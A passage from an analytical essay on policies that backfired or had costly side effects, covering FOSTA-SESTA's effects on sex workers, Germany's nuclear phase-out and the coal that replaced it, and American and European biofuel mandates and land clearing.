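Craigslist opened an "erotic services" section in one city after another from 2002. Three economists at Baylor and West Virginia universities estimated that the section's arrival cut the murder rate for women by 17.4 percent, and they found "modest evidence" of fewer rapes. They attributed this to sex workers moving indoors and finding safer clients. John Samples of the libertarian Cato Institute cited the result in an article against the bill, and Senator Ron Wyden had the article printed in the Congressional Record.

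The estimate is hard to accept at face value. It covers all women, so if the section saved only sex workers, they must have made up at least 17 percent of murdered women before it opened, a very large share for such a small group. Other changes that coincided with Craigslist's expansion could have caused some of the fall. Even if the figure is right, it measures what happened when a city got such a section for the first time. Closing a site in 2018 would do less harm if its users had somewhere similar to go, as they did in 2010.

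So sex workers probably did become less safe, but these figures do not show by how much.

### What the critics warned

On 27 February 2018, the day of the House vote, the Justice Department sent the House a letter objecting to the bill's definition of "participation in a venture", a phrase in the existing trafficking law. Prosecutors already had to prove that a defendant knowingly benefited from a trafficking venture and knew what an ad was selling. The department warned that the new definition would affect prosecutions by "effectively creating additional elements that prosecutors must prove at trial". It also called a clause applying part of the law to past conduct unconstitutional.

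Opponents made the Justice Department's letter sound more hostile than it was. The technology site Techdirt headlined its report *DOJ Tells Congress SESTA/FOSTA Will Make It MORE DIFFICULT To Catch Traffickers* (2018), and Survivors Against SESTA put an extract at the top of its page of opposition letters. Yet the Department supported the bill in the letter's opening paragraph. Congress used the Department's narrower wording for the new crime but kept the two clauses the Department disliked. The letter's warning about proof has little support in the GAO report, which attributes investigators' difficulties to foreign sites, obscure payments and private messaging.

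Sex workers' warnings were closer to what happened, and some anti-trafficking workers shared them. Freedom Network USA, the largest American network of groups that serve trafficking victims, wrote that the bill would put sex workers at risk of prosecution for "the very strategies that keep them safe". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned that the bill could reach sex workers with no connection to trafficking, and thought the risks to free speech outweighed "the uncertain benefit of the bill to the fight against sex trafficking".

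Wyden, who had co-written Section 230, predicted that the law would "do more to take down ads than to take down traffickers" and would push them overseas and onto the dark web, which requires special software to access. Sites did move overseas, but most ads stayed on the ordinary web because sellers need local buyers to find them.

### Why Congress passed it anyway

The House passed the bill by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. Few legislators wanted to vote against the mothers who had testified, and the opposition had lost much of its industry support. Facebook, IBM and Oracle had backed the Senate's version after it was amended. Wyden accused the big companies of wanting to burden smaller competitors, which could less easily afford the lawsuits. Such a burden would give the big companies the kind of incumbent advantage that Google gained from the consent rules, though Facebook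 was then under heavy public criticism and had other reasons to look cooperative.

Amendments were difficult because any change would have sent the bill back to the House, and its sponsors called both of Wyden's proposals poison pills. One would have given the Justice Department $20 million a year for five years to pursue sites that criminally facilitate trafficking. It failed by 21 votes to 78. The other would have prevented a site's efforts to moderate content from counting against it in court. Wyden wanted to reassure sites that feared learning too much about their users' posts. A lawyer for the family of a girl murdered after a trafficker sold her on Backpage replied that the proposal would exclude evidence of how Backpage had edited its ads. Wyden withdrew it, saying he expected to return to the subject once the law's effects were clear.

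Senators had heard warnings that the bill could harm sex workers. Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote the bill, said it would not criminalise information that helps people in the sex trade avoid violence or HIV, because a site that publishes it does not intend to promote prostitution. Chuck Schumer said that using the law against such information would be an impermissible misreading. Both were describing how a court should apply the law, and neither addressed the likelier problem that companies would delete the material before any case reached court.

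### What supporters can say in reply

Supporters can reasonably object that GAO did not set out to count what the campaign had mainly wanted, which was state prosecutions and lawsuits under the older trafficking law. GAO counted federal cases and lawsuits that used the new crime. Senator Claire McCaskill, a former prosecutor, argued that state powers mattered most because local prosecutors handle more than 90 percent of American criminal cases.

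Victims have since sued several large sites, with mixed results. In *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2023) lists an important appeal that Reddit won and a case that the video-chat site Omegle failed to have dismissed. Letting victims sue was a goal in itself, and the campaign at least partly achieved it.

It is unknown whether the law reduced trafficking. In 2019, the internet was still traffickers' main way of finding buyers in 84 percent of the active federal cases where the method was known. The trade had not left the internet, but criminal cases reflect what prosecutors pursue, not how much trafficking there is. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that FOSTA-SESTA backfired on its main goal. For most of the coalition behind the law, the harm to sex workers was a side effect, though some supporters may have welcomed it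 because they wanted to shrink prostitution as a whole.

Better evidence would require Congress to ask for it. Warren has supported a bill to study the law's effects on sex workers, but Brookings found that Congress had little interest in reviewing the law.

### The law since 2023

In July 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the main constitutional challenge to FOSTA-SESTA in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (2023), which still appears to be the leading decision in 2026. But the court read the law narrowly, holding that the new crime does not cover speech that argues for legalising prostitution or that "discusses, educates, or informs about prostitution" (quoted by the plaintiffs in *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA*, 2023).

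The EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers worked on the challenge, said the ruling gave sex workers and their advocates better protection but left online services uncertain about their legal position. A narrow reading of the law helps speakers who might be prosecuted, but it does much less for people who relied on a website that closed in 2018, because companies that shut down sites out of fear of the law have no obligation to reopen them.

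## Germany's exit from nuclear power

In April 2023 Germany shut its last three nuclear reactors, and the movement that had opposed them since the 1970s got everything it had asked for. Power companies could not comply in name only, because a reactor is either running or it isn't. The harm came from the coal and gas plants that ran instead. This is *substitution*, the replacement of a restricted product or activity by another, which may be more harmful. Economists have measured it unusually closely in Germany, and people also use the German case as an analogy when arguing about restraining AI.

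### From the first protests to the last reactor

Germany built its first nuclear power stations in the 1960s and opened its last new reactor in 1989. Protesters gathered at several sites in the 1970s, and opposition to nuclear power became one of the Green party's founding principles (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*). In 1986 the Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive fallout over much of the country and turned many more people against nuclear power.

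In 1998 the Greens entered national government as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. Within two years the coalition had negotiated a plan to ban new reactors and close the existing ones by about 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition postponed the closures, which would have kept the last reactors running into the 2030s.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. About 250,000 Germans protested in the following weeks. Merkel's government suspended the extension and, within four days of the accident, took eight older reactors offline. By the end of May it had decided to close all seventeen of Germany's reactors by 2022. According to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, the only politicians who opposed the decision wanted a faster exit.

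The eight reactors never reopened. Three more closed between 2015 and 2019 and another three in December 2021. The last three ran a few months past their deadline because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis.

### Estimating what ran instead

Grid operators generally use the cheapest available power first. Wind and solar cost almost nothing to run, and an existing reactor costs only about $10 per megawatt-hour, less than any coal or gas plant. When a reactor closes, wind and solar farms can't immediately replace its output because they already produce as much as the weather allows. A more expensive plant has to start up instead, in Germany or a neighboring country.

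*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) examines which plants replaced the lost nuclear output. A before-and-after comparison would not have been enough, because the output of coal plants would have changed even without the phase-out. After 2011, coal became much cheaper, gas became more expensive, and renewable capacity doubled.

They had hourly output for individual German plants above 100 megawatts, but only for 2015 to 2017. They used about 4.5 million observations to train a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model predicted each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, weather, fuel costs, the availability of other plants and the plant's own characteristics. They treated border connections as plants too, so the model also predicted imports. Because the inputs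 went back to 2010, the model could estimate output for years without plant-level data.

For the counterfactual, they assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80 percent of capacity on average. They subtracted that electricity from the demand left for other plants and ran the model again. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the closures' effect.

On data held back from training, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 percent of the variation in annual output. That is good for this kind of work, but the method gives no standard errors, and no test can check the model's predictions for a Germany that kept its reactors.

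The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Most of the rest presumably came from lignite, a soft brown coal. Annual carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36.3 million tonnes, or 13 percent.

Finally, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the deaths caused by the pollution. They used each plant's reported emission rates for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, along with existing estimates of the health damage from some 400 large European coal plants, and arrived at about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million, a figure economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying.

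| Effect of the closures, per year | Billions of 2017 dollars |
|---|---|
| Costlier electricity generation and imports | 1.6 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of CO₂ | 1.8 |
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Avoided accident and waste costs | −0.2 |
| Net cost (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 12.2 |

Deaths make up more than 70 percent of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on the accuracy of the pollution figures. To check it, the economists compared plants' output with readings from nearby air-quality monitors and counted only people living within 20 kilometres. This put the cost of deaths at $4.3 billion, half the main estimate for deaths. They call the two results remarkably consistent, which overstates the agreement. They have sound reasons for preferring the larger figure, since it covers more pollutants and takes better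 account of how far pollution travels, but a factor of two in the largest item is a lot of uncertainty.

### The lower estimate of 2022

The journal version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The working paper's estimate of $12.2 billion was roughly €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates, well above the new range.

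The drop may be partly because the published study uses data up to 2019 and, according to Deschenes, allows for the closures having accelerated investment in renewables. But that allowance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. When the working paper assumed 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity by 2017 if the reactors had stayed open, its cost estimate fell only to $10.4 billion. The estimate fell much further, to $6.4 billion, when a death was valued at $3 million, an OECD figure that the economists considered very low. A different treatment of deaths could therefore account for most of the drop.

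The published range is better to use than the older, higher estimate. The figure of 1,100 deaths belongs to the older estimate, so quoting it beside the €3 billion figure mixes two calculations.

### What the closures bought

The benefit of closing a reactor comes mostly from avoiding a possible accident. Studies cited in the working paper put the external costs of nuclear accidents and waste at €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour, and Jarvis and colleagues used $3. Even at $30 per megawatt-hour, the benefit of the closures was only about $2 billion a year.

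They also asked how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to break even. Over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032, a cost of $12 billion a year adds up to about $250 billion. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost is about $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even if Germany had otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of an accident that costly over the same period.

The real chance was far smaller. One estimate they cite puts the chance of an accident on that scale at 50 percent every 60 to 150 years for all the world's reactors combined. Germany had under 4 percent of those reactors, so if its plants were of average safety, the chance over 21 years was about 1 percent at most. Even with the lower costs published in 2022, €3 billion a year, the break-even chance is still around 9 percent, well above that.

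An accident worse than Fukushima would change these figures, and one in Germany could harm many people because the country is densely populated. A very cautious government might also accept a steady loss to rule out a catastrophe. The table also leaves out peace of mind, which may be part of why 81 percent of Germans backed the exit in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests the exit was also popular because people can see a nuclear accident and name its cause, but can't trace a particular death to pollution from a particular chimney.

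### Coal declined anyway

Supporters of the exit can point out that coal did not replace the lost nuclear power. Coal plants generated about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity rose from 52.1 to 112.5 gigawatts. Coal still supplied around 204 terawatt-hours in 2018 (*Effects of a Coal Phase-Out on Market Dynamics*, 2019), but roughly half that by 2024. In *Nuclear Phase-out* (Haywood, Perera and Tansini, 2024), the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of 180 environmental groups, argues that renewables, energy savings and flexible demand can replace nuclear power across Europe.

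The German figures support that claim, since new renewables generated more than enough to replace the closed reactors' output. But they could have replaced coal instead. Suppose that wind and solar output grows by 60 units while reactors that produced 50 units close. Coal and gas plants then generate 10 units less, but they would have generated 60 less if the reactors had stayed open. By the working paper's estimate, keeping the reactors open would have meant burning about a third less hard coal for electricity and a quarter less gas. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal was worse than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run.

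### Four versions of what would have happened

All of this assumes that the wind farms would have been built anyway. The government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent after the 2011 decision, and the $10.4 billion estimate accounts for that increase. But the coalition that planned the nuclear exit had also introduced guaranteed prices for renewable power in 2000, and German demand for solar panels then helped make them cheaper worldwide. If the anti-nuclear movement made those subsidies possible, Germany without it might have kept its reactors but built far fewer wind and solar farms.

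That could easily outweigh the losses, but it justifies the movement more than the closures, because the subsidies were in place for a decade before Fukushima, including the months when Merkel's extension was in force. Perhaps the Greens could not have kept their supporters united behind renewables without also promising to close reactors. None of the cost estimates account for that possibility.

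Jarvis and colleagues compared the phase-out with a Germany in which the reactors kept running. This is the right comparison for judging the whole campaign, which won the decisions of both 2000 and 2011, but it overstates how much changed because of Fukushima. The 2011 decision largely restored the plan of 2000, under which every reactor would have closed by about 2022, presumably with the oldest going first. Compared with that plan, Merkel's reversal only brought some closures forward.

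Estimates from opponents of the exit vary even more. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues published by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, assumed that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost nuclear electricity. WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* gives the result as 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and a death toll that by now probably exceeds 20,000. But Pineda and Núñez-Mujica also worked with colleagues on *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025), which estimates 230 million tonnes and 5,800 deaths.

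The 98 percent assumption doesn't match how the market behaved, since hard coal replaced only a little over half of the lost output in the working paper's estimate. It makes more sense as a claim about policy, because a government that kept its reactors could have ordered coal plants to close first. Germany has since ordered them to close by 2038. But most of WePlanet's death toll depends on a political guess that a German government would have ordered coal closures in 2011.

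By all of these estimates except the one that credits the movement with the renewables, the exit led to additional deaths. For people who only wanted the reactors closed, the campaign succeeded and those deaths were a side effect. But many supporters also wanted less pollution and a stable climate, and the closures probably set back both goals during the 2010s. The harm to the climate is less certain than the harm to health, because the EU caps the total emissions of power stations. Additional German emissions should eventually have left fewer permits for everyone else, but people who lived near the coal plants still breathed the smoke.

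### What forecasters got right, and what they left out

Economists expected much of this. Thure Traber and Claudia Kemfert (2012) and Brigitte Knopf and colleagues (2014) modelled the German power system with and without the exit. They calculated that without the exit, Germany would need 4 gigawatts less fossil-fuel capacity by 2020, or 8 gigawatts less by 2030. According to Jarvis and colleagues, the consensus in this small literature was that fossil fuels would replace most of the nuclear power and that prices and carbon emissions would rise.

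Anyone who checked those forecasts against the headlines in 2017 would have thought them badly wrong.

| | 2010 | 2017 | Estimated effect of the closures (yearly average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price per megawatt-hour (2017 dollars) | $70.70 | $41.80 | $1.80 higher |
| Net electricity exports (terawatt-hours) | 3.5 | 33.5 | 10.2 lower |
| Electricity from gas (terawatt-hours) | 53.6 | 72.3 | 8.3 higher |

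Prices fell by two-fifths and exports grew almost tenfold. But the forecasts were of the difference the exit would make, and they were right about the direction of its effect on fuel, prices and emissions. The effect on prices, 3.9 percent, was small enough for cheaper coal and new renewables to outweigh it.

The forecasters said little about air pollution, which caused the largest harm. Stephen Jarvis told Grist that it had been "a second order consideration at best" in the German debate, which was about prices and carbon. A 2007 Lancet paper by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson had already put the toll from air pollution at about 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of European coal power. At that rate, the 28.5 terawatt-hours of additional hard coal power would cause about 700 deaths a year. An analyst in 2011 would have had to guess the amount of coal, but even a rough guess would have shown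 deaths in the hundreds.

The four companies that owned the reactors objected in public and in private, but they had reasons not to fight to the end. A nuclear fuel tax would have taken much of what the reactors earned under the extension, and the companies also owned many coal and gas plants. The closures reduced nuclear plants' operating profit by about $1.6 billion a year, but raised profits at lignite and hard coal plants by about $0.7 billion.

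### The argument over restarting reactors

War in Iran has pushed up gas prices, and nuclear power is back in German politics. In March 2026, the far-right AfD proposed restarting reactors. Germans who grew up in the anti-nuclear movement firmly oppose a return to nuclear power, according to *另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency.

World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that in June, former managers of several German plants wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz that a restart was technically feasible and sensible. They relied on a study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which concluded that Germany could modernise up to 14 reactors. The study assumes that dismantling stops in January 2027 and expects the electricity to be cheap enough to attract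 investors without subsidies. But the managers concede in their letter that the plants' operators have no interest in restarting them under current rules. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on news.de, accepts that much is technically possible but expects a restart to cost more than it is worth.

The government has so far focused on fossil fuels. Economics minister Katherina Reiche is promoting new gas plants (dpa-AFX, *Wirtschaftsministerin Reiche trommelt wieder für neue Gaskraftwerke*, 2026). Sepp Müller, a deputy leader of the governing conservatives in parliament, wants coal plants to run until the gas plants are ready (Rhein-Zeitung, *Unionsfraktionsvize will Kohlekraftwerke anwerfen*, 2026). In November Reiche announced plans to temporarily bring coal and oil plants out of reserve (*Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen*, 2026). Specialists in her ministry reportedly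 consider small modular reactors, a proposed type of factory-built plant, "not yet marketable" (ntv, *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW*, 2026).

Pressure on Germany to reconsider its exit is growing. In late November, an expert council at the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026). Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treats Germany as the main open question in Europe's return to nuclear power.

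A restart could be a poor investment even if the closures were a mistake. In 2011 the reactors were running, and the economist Jan Horst Keppler estimated that extending their operating lives would require about €500 million of investment per reactor. Their owners are now dismantling them. A restart would require changes to the nuclear law, new permits and replacement parts, and every month of dismantling adds to the repairs.

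## Biofuel mandates in the United States and Europe

A biofuel mandate requires companies to sell a certain amount of fuel made from plants. The United States greatly expanded its mandate in December 2007, and the EU adopted a similar target in April 2009. Many environmentalists hoped that these fuels would cut carbon emissions. As with Germany's reactor closures, the harm came from what replaced the lost supply, but the replacement is much harder to trace with biofuels. Closing a reactor leads a coal plant on the same grid to burn more coal, whereas filling a car with corn ethanol may lead a farmer in Brazil to clear a forest to grow replacement crops.

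### What the laws required

The American Renewable Fuel Standard dates from 2005. The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 raised the required volume to 36 billion gallons a year by 2022. Of that, 16 billion gallons had to be cellulosic fuel, made from grasses, stalks and wood, and about 15 billion could be corn ethanol. Refiners and importers comply by collecting credits, each equivalent to a gallon of ethanol.

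The Act also required corn ethanol to produce at least 20 percent less greenhouse gas than petrol over its life cycle, including emissions from changes in land use. But Congress exempted plants that already existed or were under construction, and a gallon of corn ethanol that easily meets the requirement earns the same credit as one that barely meets it.

The EU's Renewable Energy Directive required each member state to get 10 percent of its transport energy from renewable sources by 2020, which in practice meant mostly biofuels. Each fuel had to save at least 35 percent of the emissions of the fossil fuel it replaced, and it could not come from recently cleared forest or drained peatland. The savings calculation left out emissions from any clearing that the fuel caused indirectly, and the directive only called for the European Commission to report on the subject by the end of 2010.

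Legislators often regulate a measurable proxy for what they care about. AI laws, for example, use computing power to identify dangerous models. The biofuel laws regulated the amount of fuel, but the largest potential harm was on land that no fuel supplier owned or bought from.

### Farmers and environmentalists

*Growing Energy* (Greene, Celik and colleagues, 2004) called for a renewable fuels standard and for a coalition of farmers and environmentalists to win it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large American environmental group, published the report, and two of its contributors came from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The report mainly favored fuel from switchgrass, a prairie grass, and treated corn ethanol as a useful start. It concluded that land would not become a constraint until the middle of the century. But it had ruled out the problem in advance by assuming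 that energy crops would grow only on existing cropland and that farmers would still meet every other demand from the same fields.

The final bill passed the House 314 to 100, according to NRDC's *Good News, Bad News* (2007). In *Biofuel Mandate Launches Investment in Clean Energy Economy* (2007), NRDC said it had played "a critical role" in writing the safeguards to keep fuel crops from replacing forests and native prairie. The National Wildlife Federation's *Energy Bill Signed into Law* (2007) listed the fuel standard among the bill's good points. *What Others Are Saying About the Historic Energy Security Bill* (2007), a collection of quotations, includes praise from the National Corn Growers Association and the Renewable Fuels Association, the ethanol industry's lobby. Most of the environmental groups quoted there were celebrating the bill's fuel-economy rules for cars, which they had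 sought for decades, and some may have accepted the ethanol mandate in exchange. Other groups, including Food & Water Watch in *The Rush to Ethanol* (2007), had doubts about corn ethanol before the vote.

In a 1983 essay, the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned on moral grounds to ban Sunday alcohol sales, which gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for the day. They gained whether or not anyone drank less, just as corn growers gain from an ethanol mandate whether or not it reduces emissions. Unlike the bootleggers, corn growers lobbied openly, and environmentalists had invited them into the alliance.

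The mandate would probably have passed without the environmentalists. In January 2007 President Bush asked Congress for 35 billion gallons of renewable and alternative fuels a year by 2017, mainly to reduce dependence on oil. NRDC's influence was probably greatest on the safeguards.

The alliance did not last long. *Smart Choices for Biofuels* (2009) was already describing "a sharp environmental backlash" that January. By October 2010 the ethanol lobby was calling NRDC one of ethanol's most ardent critics. The Renewable Fuels Association's *Hypocrisy in the Name of the Planet* (2010) quoted NRDC's 2006 description of the corn ethanol industry as "the foundation from which a much larger biofuels economy will grow". The lobby was trying to embarrass an opponent, but the quotation fits what NRDC had published in 2004. Between NRDC's early support and its later criticism, researchers had quantified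 the land-use effects of biofuels.

### How burning corn can clear a forest

*Indirect land-use change* is the clearing of land to replace crops that farmers elsewhere have sold for fuel. It happens in stages.

1. An ethanol plant buys corn that would have fed livestock.
2. The price of corn rises. Some farmers switch from soybeans and wheat to corn, so those prices rise too.
3. People eat slightly less meat and grain, but demand for food barely falls, so most of the missing crop needs replacing.
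4. Farmers around the world respond to the higher prices by getting more from their fields or by ploughing up forest and grassland.
5. The cleared trees, roots and soil release their carbon as they burn or rot.

A car emits about as much carbon dioxide burning ethanol as burning petrol. Ethanol's climate advantage comes entirely from the carbon the corn absorbed as it grew. But the field would have grown a crop anyway, so a fair estimate of that advantage must subtract the emissions from replacing that crop.

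The simplest calculation is for land cleared directly to grow fuel crops. *Land Clearing and the Biofuel Carbon Debt* (Fargione, Hill and colleagues, 2008) divided the carbon dioxide released by clearing a hectare by the amount that the hectare's fuel saves each year. Clearing lowland rainforest in Indonesia or Malaysia for palm oil releases 702 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. The paper attributed 87 percent of this, about 610 tonnes, to the biodiesel and the rest to by-products. The biodiesel saves 7.1 tonnes per hectare each year, so it would take 86 years (610 ÷ 7.1) to become better for the climate than ordinary diesel.

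| Fuel and the land cleared for it | Carbon dioxide charged to the fuel (tonnes per hectare) | Yearly saving (tonnes per hectare) | Payback (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarcane ethanol, Brazilian wooded savanna | 165 | 9.8 | 17 |
| Corn ethanol, US farmland rested for 15 years | 57 | 1.2 | 48 |
| Palm biodiesel, lowland rainforest | 610 | 7.1 | 86 |
| Corn ethanol, US grassland | 111 | 1.2 | 93 |
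| Palm biodiesel, peatland rainforest | 3,000 | 7.1 | 423 |

### The estimate of 2008

Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008) extended the calculation to the whole market in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*. They used a worldwide farming model to compare 2016 with and without an extra 56 billion litres (15 billion gallons) of American corn ethanol. In the model, the extra ethanol raised corn prices by 40 percent and cut American corn exports by 62 percent.

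The ethanol used the corn from 12.8 million hectares. Distilling leaves a residue that replaces about a third of the lost animal feed, but farmers abroad generally get less from each hectare than Americans do. The model therefore projected that farmers would cultivate 10.8 million hectares of new land, including 2.8 million in Brazil and 2.2 million in the United States. The researchers assumed that farmers would clear the same mix of forest and grassland as in the 1990s, which gave an average release of 351 tonnes per hectare.

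Clearing would therefore release 10.8 million × 351, or about 3.8 billion tonnes. The ethanol would save 1.8 tonnes a year on each of the 12.8 million hectares, or about 23 million tonnes a year. At that rate, it would take roughly 165 years to offset the emissions from clearing. The published figure is 167, and the difference is probably rounding. Over 30 years, corn ethanol would cause nearly twice the emissions of petrol.

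The modelled increase was very large, since the Act left room for only about 15 billion gallons of corn ethanol in total. But when the researchers modelled an increase about half as large, land emissions per unit of fuel fell by only 10 percent. They also tried a favourable case in which better yields supplied a fifth of the replacement grain, clearing released half as much carbon, and ethanol's emissions saving, before counting land use, doubled to 40 percent. Ethanol still took 34 years to make up for the emissions from clearing. The exact figure of 167 years deserves little confidence, because it comes from one model and one decade's pattern of clearing, but corn ethanol did badly even under quite generous assumptions.

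### What happened to American farmland

*Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) compares what happened from 2008 to 2016 with a scenario in which the mandate stayed at its 2005 level, which would have meant 5.5 billion fewer gallons of ethanol a year. It estimates how the larger mandate changed crop prices, how those prices changed what farmers planted, field by field, and how the changes in planting affected soil, water and emissions.

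"Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard" reports that the expansion of the mandate raised corn prices by 31 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 70 percent. It also added 2.1 million hectares of American cropland and released almost 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from land. Greater fertiliser use increased nitrate leaching from farmland by about 5 percent, which can contaminate nearby drinking wells.

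They then took three existing estimates of ethanol's emissions and replaced the figure for American land with their own.

| Source of the original estimate | Corn ethanol compared with petrol | With the new figure for American land |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), projection for 2022 | 21% lower | 24% higher |
| California's fuel standard, 2019 | 24% lower | 12% higher |
| GREET, a model from Argonne National Laboratory, 2020 | 42% lower | 3% lower |

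Lark and colleagues overstate what their table supports when they say in their summary that ethanol's emissions are no lower than petrol's and "likely at least 24% higher". The 24 percent depends on EPA's estimate for land clearing abroad, which is more than five times GREET's. Putting one study's number into another's total may also count some fertiliser emissions twice. Without the nitrous oxide from fertiliser, the 24 percent falls to about 15. Lark and colleagues call for a full reanalysis with consistent methods.

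Researchers who consider corn ethanol cleaner than petrol have objected to both studies. Within a week of the 2008 paper, Michael Wang and Zia Haq replied in their *Letter to Science* (2008) that analysts had been studying land-use change since the early 1990s. Wang, who works at Argonne, also co-wrote *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"* (Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues, 2022), which disputed the newer estimate. The team that produced that estimate published its *Reply to Taheripour et al.* in April 2022, and economists at the Department of Agriculture published a *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* that December.

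The estimates differ mainly in how much carbon they attribute to land-use change. GREET adds about 7 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule of fuel for land-use change worldwide. The 2022 study adds 39 for the United States alone, and the 2008 study added 104. Petrol's total is about 93, so the choice of land-use figure can determine whether a biofuel appears to emit less than petrol.

EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), the rule for 2026 and 2027, uses several models to compare greenhouse gas emissions with all the required fuels to emissions without the mandate. The mandate increased emissions by 1 million tonnes a year in one estimate and reduced them by 17 million and 31 million in the others. Even the largest reduction is only about half a percent of American emissions. Corn ethanol has probably done much less for the climate than its supporters promised in 2007, but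 the evidence doesn't establish that the American mandate as a whole backfired.

### Palm oil and Europe's retreat

The case against the European target is stronger because European cars run largely on diesel, and biodiesel comes from vegetable oil. Producers used both palm oil and European rapeseed oil, which food companies could replace with palm oil. Indonesia and Malaysia supplied 86 percent of the world's palm oil at the time, and Fargione and colleagues cited an estimate that 27 percent of concessions for new plantations were on peatland rainforest, the worst type of land in their table.

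The EU's ban on fuel from recently cleared land could not prevent this, because a biodiesel company could buy from an old plantation while a food company bought from a new one. Searchinger and colleagues had warned in 2008 that rules covering only direct clearing would have little effect for this reason.

In a 2015 modelling study for the Commission, Hugo Valin's team estimated that land-use change alone gave palm biodiesel more than twice the emissions of fossil diesel. The same year, the EU limited the amount of food-crop fuel that could count towards the target to 7 percent of transport energy. In 2018 it decided to freeze the contribution of the riskiest fuels at 2019 levels and phase it out by 2030. The Commission then found that 45 percent of the growth in palm plantations since 2008 was on forest or other carbon-rich land, compared with 8 percent for soybeans. Palm oil therefore fell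 under the phase-out, apart from certified low-risk supplies. Companies may still sell the palm biodiesel that no longer counts towards the target. Indonesia and Malaysia challenged the limits at the World Trade Organization, whose panels accepted the EU's environmental aim but faulted some of the ways it had applied the rules.

For palm biodiesel, the target very probably backfired on the climate. It is less clear that the target was a victory for campaigners, because by 2008 Friends of the Earth, Oxfam and others were asking the EU to drop it.

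### What was known before the votes

Members of Congress had no good estimate of indirect clearing when they voted. The 2008 paper appeared online on 7 February, seven weeks after Bush signed the Act. According to the paper, many earlier studies had acknowledged emissions from land-use change but left them out because they were difficult to quantify. This had the same effect on the studies' totals as setting those emissions to zero, a value that nobody who understood the problem would have chosen.

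Someone could have produced an estimate sooner. The energy researcher Mark Delucchi published one in 2005, without a formal farming model. A 2006 study linked soybean prices to the clearing of Brazilian rainforest. In 2007, economists at Iowa State University, several of whom worked on the 2008 paper, published projections of how ethanol would affect grain markets. Congress also knew enough to mention land-use change in the Act, though it weakened the test by exempting existing plants.

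The EU had less excuse, because it adopted its target 14 months after the 2008 paper and nine months after a British government review led by Ed Gallagher recommended slowing the growth of biofuels until better controls were in place.

### Who defends the mandate now

The cellulosic fuel that NRDC wanted most was never produced in large quantities. The 2007 Act called for 16 billion gallons of it by 2022. EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026) require 1.36 billion credits in 2026, mostly from gas captured from rotting waste and used in trucks and buses. The standards keep the implied requirement of 15 billion gallons for corn ethanol, although EPA expects supply to fall short. Other biofuels can fill the gap, and EPA expects most of their growth to come from soybean oil.

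Losing environmentalists' support made little difference to the mandate because its other supporters still profit from it. The same lock-in protects cookie banners. EPA projects that the mandate will add 22 cents to the price of a gallon of diesel in 2027. That cost is spread over every driver and haulier, while the gains go to farmers and fuel producers, who know that they come from the mandate. In March 2026 President Trump announced the highest volumes in the programme's history at a White House celebration of agriculture, and EPA's announcement (2026) described the rule as "putting American farmers first".

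The National Wildlife Federation, which had welcomed the standard in 2007, helped fund the critical 2022 study, according to *Setting the Record Straight on the Environmental Outcomes of the Renewable Fuel Standard* (Cooper, 2022). Geoff Cooper, who heads the ethanol lobby, called the study's account "completely fictional and erroneous".

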